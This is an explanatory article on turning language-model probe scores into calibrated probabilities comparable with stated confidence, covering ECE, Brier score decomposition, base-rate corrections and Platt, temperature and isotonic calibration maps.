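# Turning a language model's internal probe scores into probabilities that can be compared with its stated confidence

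## Probes, stated confidence and what calibration means

A user can ask a large language model how likely its answer to a question is to be right, and the model may write "70 percent." This figure is the model's stated confidence, which research papers often call verbalized confidence. The model also computes many internal numbers while it works through the question. Researchers with access to those numbers can train a probe, a small classifier that uses them to predict whether the answer is right. The probe's output also looks like a confidence, so a single answer can have two such figures.

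### Activations and probes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, and these vectors are the model's activations. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) uses two models, each with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. In either model, a 20-token question produces 640 vectors, or about 2.6 million numbers.

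In a model that processes text from left to right, the vector at a token can reflect only that token and the ones before it. The last token of the question is therefore the first whose vector can reflect the whole question, and only the vectors at later tokens can also reflect the answer. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, use the vector at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *The ACUTE Protocol*, average the vectors over all the tokens of the answer.

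A linear probe takes one such vector, h, and computes a weighted sum:

z = w·h + b

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and b is a constant. Many probes then pass z through the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which converts any number to one between 0 and 1. A z of 0 becomes 0.50, 0.85 becomes 0.70 and 3 becomes 0.95. To train the probe, a researcher collects activations for many questions, labels each answer right or wrong, and adjusts w and b to fit the outputs to the labels as closely as possible, leaving the language model unchanged. The output is a raw score, and even a score of 0.70 shouldn't be treated as a 70% probability until someone has checked the probe's scores against outcomes.

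The method goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which fitted linear classifiers to the layers of image-recognition networks and compared these probes to thermometers that measure temperature at many places at once. In one network, ResNet-50, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99 percent at the input to 31 percent at the last block. Since no layer can add information about the picture that the input lacked, the falling error means that deeper layers put the information into a form that a weighted sum can pick out. A probe's failure at some layer therefore does not prove that the information is absent there.

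### How researchers came to have two figures

In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) reported what they believed was the first language model to express calibrated uncertainty about its own answers in ordinary language. They trained GPT-3 further on about 10,000 arithmetic examples, each with a question, GPT-3's own answer and a confidence such as "61%" or "medium." The confidence was GPT-3's measured accuracy on that type of problem. Earlier work had used the probabilities a model assigns to tokens, but these depend on how a claim is worded. If a claim has twenty good paraphrases, each may get a low probability even though the model is rarely wrong about the claim.

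Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) obtained two other probabilities in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. For P(True), they showed a model its own proposed answer, asked whether it was true or false, and took the probability the model gave to the "True" option. For P(IK), short for "I know," they added an extra output to the model and trained it to predict, from the question alone, how often the model would answer correctly. The labels came from 30 sampled answers per question. They trained the entire model along with the new output, which can change the activations as well as read them, so P(IK) is not strictly a probe reading.

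Azaria and Mitchell recorded two language models' activations for 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, such as cities and chemical elements, without changing the models. They trained a classifier, a small neural network rather than a weighted sum, on five topics and tested it on the sixth. At the best layer, it labeled 71 percent of sentences correctly for one model and 83 percent for the other; guessing would get 50 percent. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) reports that later researchers found these classifiers failed on sentences containing the word "not." *Truth is Universal* (2024) attributes the failure to training only on affirmative sentences, and describes linear classifiers that worked on new topics once the training data included negated sentences.

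A probe for whether other people's sentences are true differs from a correctness probe, which predicts whether the model's own answer is right. Subramani and colleagues train correctness probes on multiple-choice questions, calls to software tools and summaries of scientific papers. A correctness probe's output is the one to compare with a stated "70 percent," since both concern the same answer.

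### Calibration and discrimination

Probabilities are calibrated if, at every value, they match the share of answers that are right. For example, about 70 percent of the answers given a probability of 70 percent should be right. Discrimination is a separate property. A score discriminates well if right answers tend to get higher values than wrong ones, whatever the values are. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores above a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

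A made-up example shows how the two differ. A model answers ten questions and gets six right, so the base rate (the share of right answers) is 0.6. The answers come with three different scores.

| Answer | Outcome | Constant score | Inflated score | Graded score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 2 | right | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 3 | right | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 4 | right | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
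| 5 | right | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 6 | right | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 7 | wrong | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 8 | wrong | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 9 | wrong | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 10 | wrong | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The constant score is perfectly calibrated, because 60 percent of the answers marked 0.6 are right, but its AUROC is 0.5. The inflated score ranks every right answer above every wrong one, so its AUROC is 1, but it is miscalibrated, because none of the answers marked 0.8 are right. The graded score is calibrated, because four of the five answers marked 0.8 are right and two of the five marked 0.4 are right. It also partly separates right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.71.

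A reliability diagram groups answers into bins of similar probability and plots a point for each bin, with the probability on the horizontal axis and the share of correct answers on the vertical axis. Points on the diagonal indicate calibration, those below it overconfidence, and those above it underconfidence. The constant score gives a single point at (0.6, 0.6). The graded score gives two points on the diagonal. The inflated score gives one point slightly above the diagonal, at (0.9, 1.0), and one far below it, at (0.8, 0).

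The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into the average vertical distance from the diagonal:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ/N) · |aₖ − cₖ|

N is the number of answers, nₖ is the number in bin k, aₖ is the share of answers in that bin that are right, and cₖ is the bin's average confidence. With one bin for each distinct value, the ECE is 0 for the constant and graded scores and 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.38 for the inflated score.

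On real data, the measured calibration error depends on how the predictions are binned. Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions in each. Ghosh and colleagues use bins of equal width, and their probe's ECE rises from 0.034 to 0.050 on the same 842 questions when they use fifteen bins instead of ten.

### The forecaster who always states the base rate

The constant score in the table has an ECE of zero, as does any forecaster who always states the base rate. All the predictions fall in one bin, where confidence equals accuracy by construction. But they don't help anyone decide which of the ten answers to double-check, because all ten have the same score.

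Subramani and colleagues give the example of a model that is right half the time. An estimator that assigns 1 to every right answer and 0 to every wrong one has an ECE of 0, and so does one that always assigns 0.5. An estimator that assigns 0.75 to every right answer and 0.25 to every wrong one has an ECE of 0.25, the worst of the three, even though a user could separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly by trusting only those scored above 0.5.

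The base-rate forecaster is well calibrated only when its forecast is close to the base rate of the questions at hand. Lin and colleagues' baselines included a constant forecast fitted to the addition and subtraction problems in their training set. Its calibration error was 8.5 percentage points on somewhat harder multiplication and division problems. On easier questions, where GPT-3's median accuracy was 65 percent compared with 21 percent in training, the error was 31.1 points.

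### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score gives credit for calibration and for sorting at once. It is the mean squared difference between the probability pᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, where yᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/N) · Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better, and a forecaster who always says 0.5 gets 0.25 whatever happens. In the table, the graded score gets 0.200, the constant score 0.240, and the inflated score 0.262, which is the worst of the three even though the inflated score sorts perfectly.

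A little algebra explains this. Take a group of answers that all received the probability p, and let a be the share of them that are right. Their average Brier score is a(1 − p)² + (1 − a)p², which rearranges to (p − a)² + a(1 − a). The expression is smallest when p equals a, so a forecaster does best by stating the probability that he really expects; statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. The squared gap (p − a)² is the price of miscalibration. The remainder, a(1 − a), is small when the group is nearly all right or nearly all wrong. Averaged over all groups, the remainder equals r(1 − r), where r is the base rate, minus the average of (a − r)². Hence

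Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

with

reliability = Σₖ (nₖ/N) · (pₖ − aₖ)²

resolution = Σₖ (nₖ/N) · (aₖ − r)²

uncertainty = r(1 − r)

The meteorologist Allan Murphy published this split in 1973. The name "reliability" is confusing because a lower value is better. Resolution is higher when the probabilities sort cases into groups whose accuracy differs, and in a reliability diagram it corresponds to how far the points spread vertically around the base rate. Uncertainty depends only on the questions and the answers, so the choice of probabilities can't change it.

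The sum is 0 − 0 + 0.24 for the constant score, 0 − 0.04 + 0.24 for the graded score, and 0.262 − 0.24 + 0.24 for the inflated score. The inflated score has the maximum possible resolution, but its calibration error of 0.262 more than cancels the benefit. With enough known outcomes, one can correct this error by fitting a calibration map, a function that turns 0.9 into 1 and 0.8 into 0. Relabeling the constant score would not help, because it has the same value in every case.

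The base-rate forecaster's Brier score is the uncertainty term, so *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) treats a forecast as useful only if its resolution exceeds its reliability term. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out that resolution ignores direction. A score that gives 0 to every right answer and 1 to every wrong one has maximal resolution, even though its AUROC is 0 and its reliability term is the worst possible. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, showed that other strictly proper scores decompose in the same way, so the distinction between reliability and resolution is not specific to squared error.

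In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) compared ChatGPT's stated confidence on trivia questions with its sampling agreement, which is how often ten attempts gave the same answer. Stated confidence had about half the ECE (0.068 against 0.140). But after they rescaled each measure with a single fitted parameter, the Brier scores were nearly equal, at 0.138 and 0.142. Most of the apparent advantage of stated confidence therefore seems to have come from how the scores were scaled.

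Ghosh and colleagues found a sharper contrast in small Qwen2.5 models, on 842 questions with a base rate of 28 percent. With ten bins, stated confidence had a lower ECE than sampling agreement (0.033 against 0.068), but half the resolution (0.032 against 0.064) and a worse Brier score (0.171 against 0.147). Its ECE was low because it stayed close to the base rate. After fitting to outcomes, it never rose above 50 percent in nine of the ten combinations of model and task. Their probe fell between the two, with a resolution of 0.052 and a Brier score of 0.152, although they had trained it to predict whether the model's repeated answers would agree rather than whether they were correct.

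A low ECE is thus weak evidence that a stated percentage carries information about the particular answer beside it. Finding that a probe and a stated confidence are both calibrated would not help much either, since two calibrated scores can still differ on nearly every question. In the table, the constant and graded scores differ on every question. The two figures have to be compared answer by answer, and the comparison makes sense only if both are probabilities of the same event. When a model says "70 percent," is there an internal number in the same units to compare it with?

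## Why a probe's raw score is not a probability

A correctness probe's raw score can't be compared directly with a model's stated "70 percent," even though it often lies between 0 and 1. The score's size depends on the loss and penalty researchers used to train the probe, the share of training answers that were right, and what the labels recorded. Two probes can rank every answer in the same order, yet one may give an answer 0.70 and the other 0.93.

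### The loss and the penalty

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b to minimize the loss, a measure of error. Most linear probes use the logistic loss, also called cross-entropy. This loss is −log p for a right answer and −log(1 − p) for a wrong one, where p is the logistic function of z = w·h + b.

Suppose the training data are linearly separable, meaning that some w and b give every right answer a positive z and every wrong answer a negative one. Multiplying w and b by three then moves every p closer to its label and lowers the loss on every example. For an answer with a z of 0.85, p rises from 0.70 to 0.93, and multiplying by ten instead raises it to 0.9998. The ranking of the answers doesn't change, so neither does the AUROC. Since a larger multiple always lowers the loss further, no finite weights minimize it. During training, the scores move toward 0 and 1 until a penalty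 on large weights or a limit on the number of training steps stops them.

A probe's training data is often separable because activation vectors are so long. A weighted sum can separate any labeling of n points in d dimensions, even a random one, as long as n is at most d + 1 and the points are in general position. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, trained probes on 800 true and false medical statements, with 2,304 to 4,096 activations per statement. They used a penalty, but many scores still ended up near 0 or 1. On one statistics question, a probe gave the wrong answer a score of 1.000 and the right answer 0.003.

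They also rewrote the statements in several styles and found the cut-off that best separated true from false in each. For Llama-3-8B, it was 0.64 in textbook style, 0.97 in a patient's words, 1.00 in clinical shorthand and 0.04 in slang. Some of this variation may come from the method, since they chose the layer separately for each style and found each cut-off on the same 200 statements that they scored. Still, the AUROC only fell from 0.81 to about 0.70, so the change in style affected the probe's ranking of true statements above false ones much less than the scale of its scores.

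The usual penalty adds a multiple of the sum of squared weights to the loss. A very strong penalty shrinks the weights w almost to zero, so every answer scores close to the training set's base rate. A weak penalty lets scores get close to 0 or 1. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried eleven strengths on two models that reason step by step before answering. The strength they chose for one model was 200 times the strength they chose for the other.

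Some probes have no probability scale at all. A difference-of-means probe takes the average activation vector of the true statements, subtracts the average of the false ones, and scales the result to length 1 to get w. The score w·h is a position along that direction, in whatever units the activations have, and the cut-off lies halfway between the two averages. Mishra and colleagues found that this probe sorted statements as well as the logistic one, with a mean AUROC of 0.724 against 0.721. But how far above the halfway point is 70 percent? If the scores in each class follow a bell curve with the same variance σ², and the class averages lie a distance D apart, the answer comes from

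log-odds = D · (score − midpoint)/σ² + log(r/(1 − r))

where r is the base rate. Building the probe fixes D and the midpoint but uses neither σ² nor r. Max-margin probes, which look for the boundary with the widest gap between classes, lack a scale too. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes turning their scores into probabilities with a second model fitted on separate statements.

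A third option is to fit the weighted sum to labels of 0 and 1 by minimizing squared error. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, did this for language models that judge which of two responses is better, labeling each verdict by whether it was correct. A weighted sum can be −0.1 or 1.2, so they set scores below 0 to 0 and scores above 1 to 1.

### The base rate of the training set

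Many researchers balance their training data so that half of the examples are true. Mishra and colleagues pair each medical question with one correct and one wrong answer, and *LUMOS* (2026) does the same for general questions. The model's own answers may be right far more or less often than half the time. Xi and colleagues found that Qwen3-14B answered 73 percent of TriviaQA questions correctly, but only 7 percent of those in SimpleQA-Verified, a harder set of factual questions.

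Bayes' rule shows what a change of base rate does to a score. For answers with a given raw score s,

P(right | s)/P(wrong | s) = [P(s | right)/P(s | wrong)] · r/(1 − r)

The ratio in square brackets measures how much more common the score is among right answers than among wrong ones. Write logit(p) for log(p/(1 − p)) and take logarithms. The probability of a right answer then has a logit equal to the logarithm of that ratio plus logit(r). If the ratio is the same in the old data and the new, it cancels when we subtract one equation from the other:

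logit(p_new) = logit(p_old) + logit(new base rate) − logit(old base rate)

Suppose a probe is trained on data in which half the examples are true, and 70 percent of the training examples it scores at 0.70 are true. The odds that an example with this score is true are then 7/3. If the probe is used on answers of which only 30 percent are right, the base-rate odds fall from 1 to 3/7. Multiplying 7/3 by 3/7 gives 1, so the same score now corresponds to a probability of 0.50.

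Counting cases gives the same result. Suppose that 14 percent of right answers and 6 percent of wrong ones get a score of about 0.70. Among 500 right and 500 wrong answers, 70 right and 30 wrong ones would get that score, so 70 percent of them would be right. Among 300 right and 700 wrong answers, 42 of each would get it, so half would be right. By the same formula, a score of 0.70 would correspond to an 86 percent chance of being right at Qwen3-14B's accuracy on TriviaQA and a 14 percent chance at its accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified.

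The correction adds the same amount to every logit, so it doesn't change their ranking. Class weights in the loss require the same kind of correction. Weighting each right answer three times as heavily as each wrong one triples the odds the probe is trained to output, just as tripling the number of right answers in the training set would.

All this assumes that the scores of right answers have the same distribution in the new data as in the old, and likewise for wrong answers. The assumption holds if someone balanced a natural dataset by discarding right answers at random. It is less safe if someone made up the wrong answers, because the wrong options in a medical exam may not produce the same activations as a model's own mistakes.

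The base-rate correction can also fail when the questions get harder. Xi and colleagues trained their probe for Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA answers, 73.5 percent of which were right. On EntityQuestions, where only 26.7 percent were right, the uncorrected scores had an ECE of just 0.014. The correction would have turned a score of 0.70 into 0.23 and made these well-calibrated scores worse. EntityQuestions seems to contain more questions that the model can't answer, and the probe gave these low scores. Low scores became more common, but an answer with a given score was still roughly as likely to be right as before.

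Radharapu and colleagues report the opposite case. One of their judge models was right on 65 to 87 percent of verdicts in the benchmarks used for training and on 94 percent in an easier one, RewardBench. The probe's scores on RewardBench were too low, and its ECE was 0.140, compared with 0.018 and 0.039 on the two training collections. They attribute this to the probe being conservative. A higher base rate with unchanged scores within each class would also make the scores too low, and correcting for the base rate would at least move them in the right direction. Deciding whether to apply that correction requires some labeled examples from the new data, not just the base rate.

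### What the label records

Even a perfectly calibrated score of 0.70 means a 70 percent chance of whatever the labels recorded. One question in Xi and colleagues' paper is which UK city was the first to be a European City of Culture, in 1990. Qwen3-14B answered York with a stated confidence of 85, but the right answer is Glasgow. Suppose that in ten attempts the model answers York seven times, Glasgow twice and Liverpool once.

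| Label | Value for this question | Meaning of a calibrated 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Truth of a given statement | 1 for "It was Glasgow," 0 for "It was York" | 70 percent of statements with this score are true, whoever wrote them |
| Correctness of the model's own answer | 0 for an attempt that gives York | 70 percent of the model's answers with this score are right |
| Success rate over repeated samples | 0.2 | On questions with this score, 70 percent of attempts succeed on average |
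| Sampling agreement | 0.7 | On questions with this score, the commonest answer takes 70 percent of attempts on average, right or wrong |

Agreement among sampled answers is the easiest of these to collect, because nobody has to know the right answer, but a model that repeats the same mistake gets a high value. The probe of Ghosh and colleagues predicts something even less closely tied to correctness. For each model and task, they measured how much ten sampled answers to each question differed in meaning, then split the questions at the median. An unadjusted 0.70 would be a 70 percent chance that the question falls in the more consistent half of its group. The median split makes the base rate about one half, however often the model is right.

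Correctness and success rate are closer relatives. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, define the success rate μ as the share of correct answers if one sampled the model on the same question forever. They estimate it from 100 samples; Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, use 50. For a score s given to a question, the expected squared error against the correctness of one sampled answer splits in the same way as a group's Brier score:

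(s − μ)² + μ(1 − μ)

The first term is the squared error against the success rate. The second comes from random variation between single answers, and no choice of s can reduce it. If μ is 0.7, a score of 0.7 has zero error against the success rate but an expected squared error of 0.21 against single answers.

A probe that reads the activations before the model starts to answer therefore has the same ideal output under both labels, the success rate, because the answer is not yet determined. Once the model has answered, the ideal outputs differ. In the example, the success rate is still 0.2, but the chance that "York" is right is 0. In practice, a correctness probe may pick up little of this difference. Xi and colleagues read the activations after the model's reasoning and just before its answer. Their probe for Qwen3-14B had AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.95 over all answers in four datasets, but only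 0.65 at separating right from wrong answers to the same question, so its score is mostly an estimate of whether the model knows the answer.

The label that matches a stated "70 percent" depends on what the prompt asked for. Radharapu and colleagues ask how likely the judge's answer is to be correct, which is what a correctness probe predicts. A truth probe also fits this prompt if it reads the model's own answer and was trained on such answers. Yang and colleagues ask for confidence in the question rather than in a particular response, and Miao and Ungar use a prompt that asks for confidence without an answer. Confidence stated in reply to these prompts should be compared with a success rate. Sampling agreement matches neither kind of prompt, because neither is about how often the model would repeat its answer.

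### Why some raw scores come out nearly calibrated

A raw score can still happen to work as a probability. Squared error, the loss used in the Brier score, and logistic loss are both strictly proper. If a group of answers all have score p and a fraction a of them are right, the average logistic loss is −a log p − (1 − a) log(1 − p). Its slope with respect to p is (p − a)/(p(1 − p)), which is zero only at p = a. With enough data from the same distribution, both losses therefore push a probe's output toward the frequency of right answers, as closely as a weighted sum can match it.

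For the logistic loss, part of this pull is exact. When training has reached the minimum, the slope with respect to b is zero, so

Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ) = 0

where pᵢ is the score of training example i and yᵢ is its label, 1 or 0. The average score therefore equals the training base rate, provided the penalty leaves b out, as it usually does. Without a penalty, the same sum with each term multiplied by any one activation is zero as well, so no single activation can predict the remaining errors. Both facts concern the training examples only.

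Xi and colleagues trained the Qwen3-14B probe with the logistic loss on 9,987 of the model's own answers, and its raw scores were well calibrated on new TriviaQA questions, with an ECE of 0.015. They had chosen the layer and the penalty by performance on a separate set of TriviaQA questions, so known outcomes had already helped set the scale of the scores.

With less training data, a probe's training loss is a poorer guide to frequencies in new data, especially if the probe is more flexible. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compares probes trained on 600 examples per subject across five models. Among the correctness probes, logistic regression had the lowest calibration error. Small neural networks had substantially higher error in every subject, apparently because they overfitted. The medical probes of Mishra and colleagues, trained on 800 statements, were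 badly calibrated even on new statements in the same style as the training data.

Two proper losses can also produce probes with different calibration when data are limited. Radharapu and colleagues trained probes for a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge on 4,000 verdicts, using several losses. On the correctness benchmarks, the ECE was 0.037 with squared error and 0.150 with cross-entropy. On RewardBench the order reversed, with 0.120 for squared error and 0.065 for cross-entropy. They describe using the weighted sum, cut off at 0 and 1, as the confidence. If they did so for the cross-entropy probe as well, part of the gap comes from leaving out the logistic function. They tried focal loss too, which gives less weight to examples the probe already gets right and is not a proper scoring rule in general. Its ECE on the correctness benchmarks ranged from 0.051 to 0.265, depending on its settings.

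Training with a proper loss does not guarantee that a probe will stay calibrated when the data change. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the TriviaQA probe of Xi and colleagues still ranked answers usefully, but its probabilities were no longer calibrated. Their good result on EntityQuestions also depended partly on which probe they chose. For each model, 40 combinations of layer, activation type and penalty did almost equally well on the held-out TriviaQA questions, with Brier scores within 0.005 of the best. For Qwen3-14B, the worst of the 40 had an ECE of 0.079 on EntityQuestions, compared with 0.014 for the chosen probe. On NQ-open, a set of questions typed into Google, the figures were 0.164 and 0.078. Since the probes were so close on TriviaQA, finding out which was best calibrated on the new datasets required outcomes from those datasets.

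## Fitting probe scores to known outcomes

Researchers fit a calibration map, a function that converts a raw score into a probability, on answers already marked right or wrong. They leave the probe unchanged.

### Three separate sets of answers

The procedure needs three sets of labeled answers. Researchers train the probe on the training set, run it on the calibration set, and fit the map to the resulting pairs of score and outcome. They then apply the probe and the map to the test set and measure the ECE and the Brier score. Choosing a layer or a penalty also uses outcomes, so researchers have to do it before using the test set.

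The map must be fitted to answers that weren't used to train the probe, because the probe's scores on its own training set are misleadingly good. If the training data are separable, those scores contain no mistakes, so a map fitted to them would push them even closer to 0 and 1. On new answers, some of the high scores belong to wrong answers, so the map usually has to move scores away from 0 and 1.

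A random split is not enough when the same question appears in several versions. The medical benchmark of Mishra and colleagues has eight versions of each of 500 facts, with a right and a wrong answer in each of four writing styles. If the textbook version of a fact were in the training set and the patient's version in the test set, the probe might score well only because it had been trained on that fact. They therefore kept all versions of a fact on the same side of the split. They trained on 400 facts and held out 100, half for fitting the maps and half for testing them. The same precaution applies to paraphrases, translations and repeated samples of the model's answer to one question.

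### Platt scaling, temperature scaling and beta calibration

Platt scaling passes the score through a logistic curve with an adjustable slope and offset:

p = σ(a·s + b)

Here σ is the logistic function and s is the probe's weighted sum before any logistic function is applied. Researchers choose a and b to minimize the logistic loss on the calibration set. This is the same kind of fit used to train the probe, but with one input instead of thousands.

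An answer with s = 2.5 has a raw score of σ(2.5) = 0.92. If the fit gives a = 0.5 and b = −0.4, then a·s + b = 0.85, and the calibrated probability is σ(0.85) = 0.70. The slope below 1 pulls extreme scores toward the middle, and the negative offset lowers all of them.

| s | Raw score, σ(s) | Slope only, σ(0.5s) | Slope and offset, σ(0.5s − 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.0 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
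| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 2.5 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| 4.0 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.83 |

Platt scaling has exactly the right shape when the scores in each class follow a bell curve and the two variances are equal. Fitting a and b then accounts for the variance and the base rate, which a difference-of-means probe leaves out. If the variances differ, the log-odds also contain a term in s², so no choice of a and b fits at every score, even with more labels.

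The correction for a changed base rate is a special case of Platt scaling, with a = 1 and b equal to the difference between the two base rates' logits. This only works if the input is in log-odds. Some implementations use the raw probability p instead, and no choice of a and b makes σ(a·p + b) leave well-calibrated probabilities unchanged. *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (2024) reports simulations of this problem for classifiers trained on data from which many examples of the more common class had been removed. Platt scaling did poorly on raw probabilities, and switching to log-odds largely fixed the problem.

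Temperature scaling drops the offset and writes the slope as 1/T, where T is the temperature:

p = σ(s/T)

Temperature scaling has a single parameter, so it is the least likely of these maps to overfit. But dividing a positive logit by T leaves it positive, so a raw score above one half stays above one half, as the "slope only" column shows with T = 2. Temperature scaling therefore can't correct a probe that scores most answers above one half when most of them are wrong. Shen (2026) derives a bound from this in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*. If every confidence is above one half and the model's accuracy is below it, the average confidence stays above one half at any temperature. The ECE is at least the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so it must exceed one half minus the accuracy.

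Beta calibration has three parameters. For a raw probability q,

p = σ(a·log q + b·log(1 − q) + c)

*Online Platt Scaling with Calibeating* (2023) notes that setting b = −a gives Platt scaling again, because log q − log(1 − q) is the logit of q. Otherwise the curve can have different slopes at its two ends. The output's log-odds rise with slope −b when q is close to 1, because log q is almost zero there, and with slope a when q is close to 0. The map can therefore shrink overconfident high scores a lot and low scores hardly at all. Fitting the extra parameter takes more data. The formula also fails when q is exactly 0 or 1, so if researchers have clipped a probe's scores at those values, they first have to move the clipped scores slightly inward.

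None of these maps changes the ranking of the answers or the AUROC, as long as the fitted curve rises throughout. On the statistics question, one of Mishra and colleagues' probes gave the wrong answer a score of 1.000 and the right one 0.003. Platt scaling moved these scores to 0.795 and 0.249, which are less extreme but leave the wrong answer ranked higher.

Fitting one curve to all answers can also hide differences between kinds of question. If a score of 0.8 goes with 90 percent accuracy in history and 50 percent in law, the curve gives some average of the two. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) grouped a model's code edits into clusters of similar cases and fitted a separate Platt curve to each cluster, using token probabilities as scores rather than a probe. Across 14 models, the separate curves did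 better than a single one, mainly on edits that respond to a reviewer's comments and less so on repairs of bugs and security flaws. However, each separate curve is fitted to only a fraction of the labels.

### Isotonic regression and histogram binning

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower chance of being right. Among all functions that never decrease, it picks the one with the smallest squared error on the calibration set. The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm finds it. The algorithm sorts the answers by score and starts with each outcome, 0 or 1, as its own estimate. Wherever an estimate is higher than the next one, it merges the two and gives both their average, and it repeats this until no violations remain. With six answers:

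| Raw score | Outcome | After first merger | After second merger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0.45 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The outcome of 1 at a score of 0.30 is higher than the 0 at 0.45, so the algorithm averages them to 0.50. That is higher than the 0 at 0.60, so it averages all three outcomes to 0.33. The estimates now never decrease as the score rises, so the algorithm stops.

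The final column also shows the method's weakness, since an answer with a score of 0.80 would get a probability of 1 based on two examples. *Better Classifier Calibration for Small Data Sets* (2020) criticizes the jumps between steps, which can give two nearly equal scores very different probabilities. With enough data, the steps become small and the method can fit any rising curve, including those that Platt scaling cannot.

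The better method can depend on the amount of calibration data. *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting* (2012) compares Platt scaling and isotonic regression on classifiers built from many small decision trees, with calibration sets of 32 to 8,192 cases. Averaged over eight problems, Platt scaling did better below about 2,000 cases because isotonic regression overfitted. This threshold doesn't always apply, since in *Low-Shot Validation* (2021) isotonic regression worked better with only tens of labels, for classifiers of very rare categories.

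Histogram binning sorts the calibration scores, cuts them into bins with equal numbers of answers, and replaces each score with the share of right answers in its bin. This discards differences within a bin, and a bin with higher scores can end up with a lower probability by chance. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) describes isotonic regression as a more flexible version in which the data determine the bins. The code in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) requires at least ten answers per bin, a safeguard that isotonic regression lacks.

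A hybrid method, scaling-binning, first fits a smooth curve such as Platt's and then groups the curve's outputs into bins. In the experiments of *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting* (2021), scaling-binning did slightly better than plain binning on small samples and slightly worse on large ones. Assuming a shape for the curve helps when labels are scarce, but is more likely to hurt calibration when there are plenty.

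### How well the maps worked

Mishra and colleagues tried Platt scaling and isotonic regression on the medical probes, in 16 combinations of four models and four writing styles. These are the ECEs, averaged over the models:

| Writing style | Raw score | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.231 | 0.086 | 0.094 |
| Patient | 0.377 | 0.151 | 0.318 |
| Clinical note | 0.356 | 0.135 | 0.215 |
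| Colloquial | 0.400 | 0.166 | 0.308 |
| Mean | 0.341 | 0.135 | 0.234 |

They suggest that isotonic regression did worse because it overfitted. This is plausible, since the calibration half held only 50 facts, or 100 statements per style. But the two methods performed almost equally well in textbook style, which had the same number of statements. They describe splitting the textbook statements but don't make clear whether they then fitted a separate map for each style. If they fitted the maps only on textbook statements, the change of style would explain much of the gap between the methods.

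The test half was just as small, which inflates all the ECE figures. If 100 perfectly calibrated scores are spread evenly over ten bins, the share of right answers in each bin still varies by chance, and the expected ECE is about 0.1. The 0.086 for textbook style after Platt scaling is therefore about what we would expect from perfectly calibrated scores on this test. Only one of the 16 combinations got below 0.05, the level that Mishra and colleagues treat as well calibrated, but even perfectly calibrated scores would rarely get that low on 100 statements. The mean raw ECE was 0.29 on all 200 held-out statements per style, compared with 0.34 on the test half.

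Shen tested the maps on stated confidence rather than probe scores, with larger test sets. Eleven models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters answered multiple-choice questions and gave each answer a confidence from 0 to 100. The questions came from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. Shen fitted the maps on 200 questions from each set, then tested them on 1,271 others from ARC-Challenge and 617 others from TruthfulQA. In the version of TruthfulQA that Shen's software loaded, the right option always came first, so Shen shuffled the options before running the models. Otherwise, a model that tended to choose A would have seemed accurate, and the maps would have been fitted to false outcomes.

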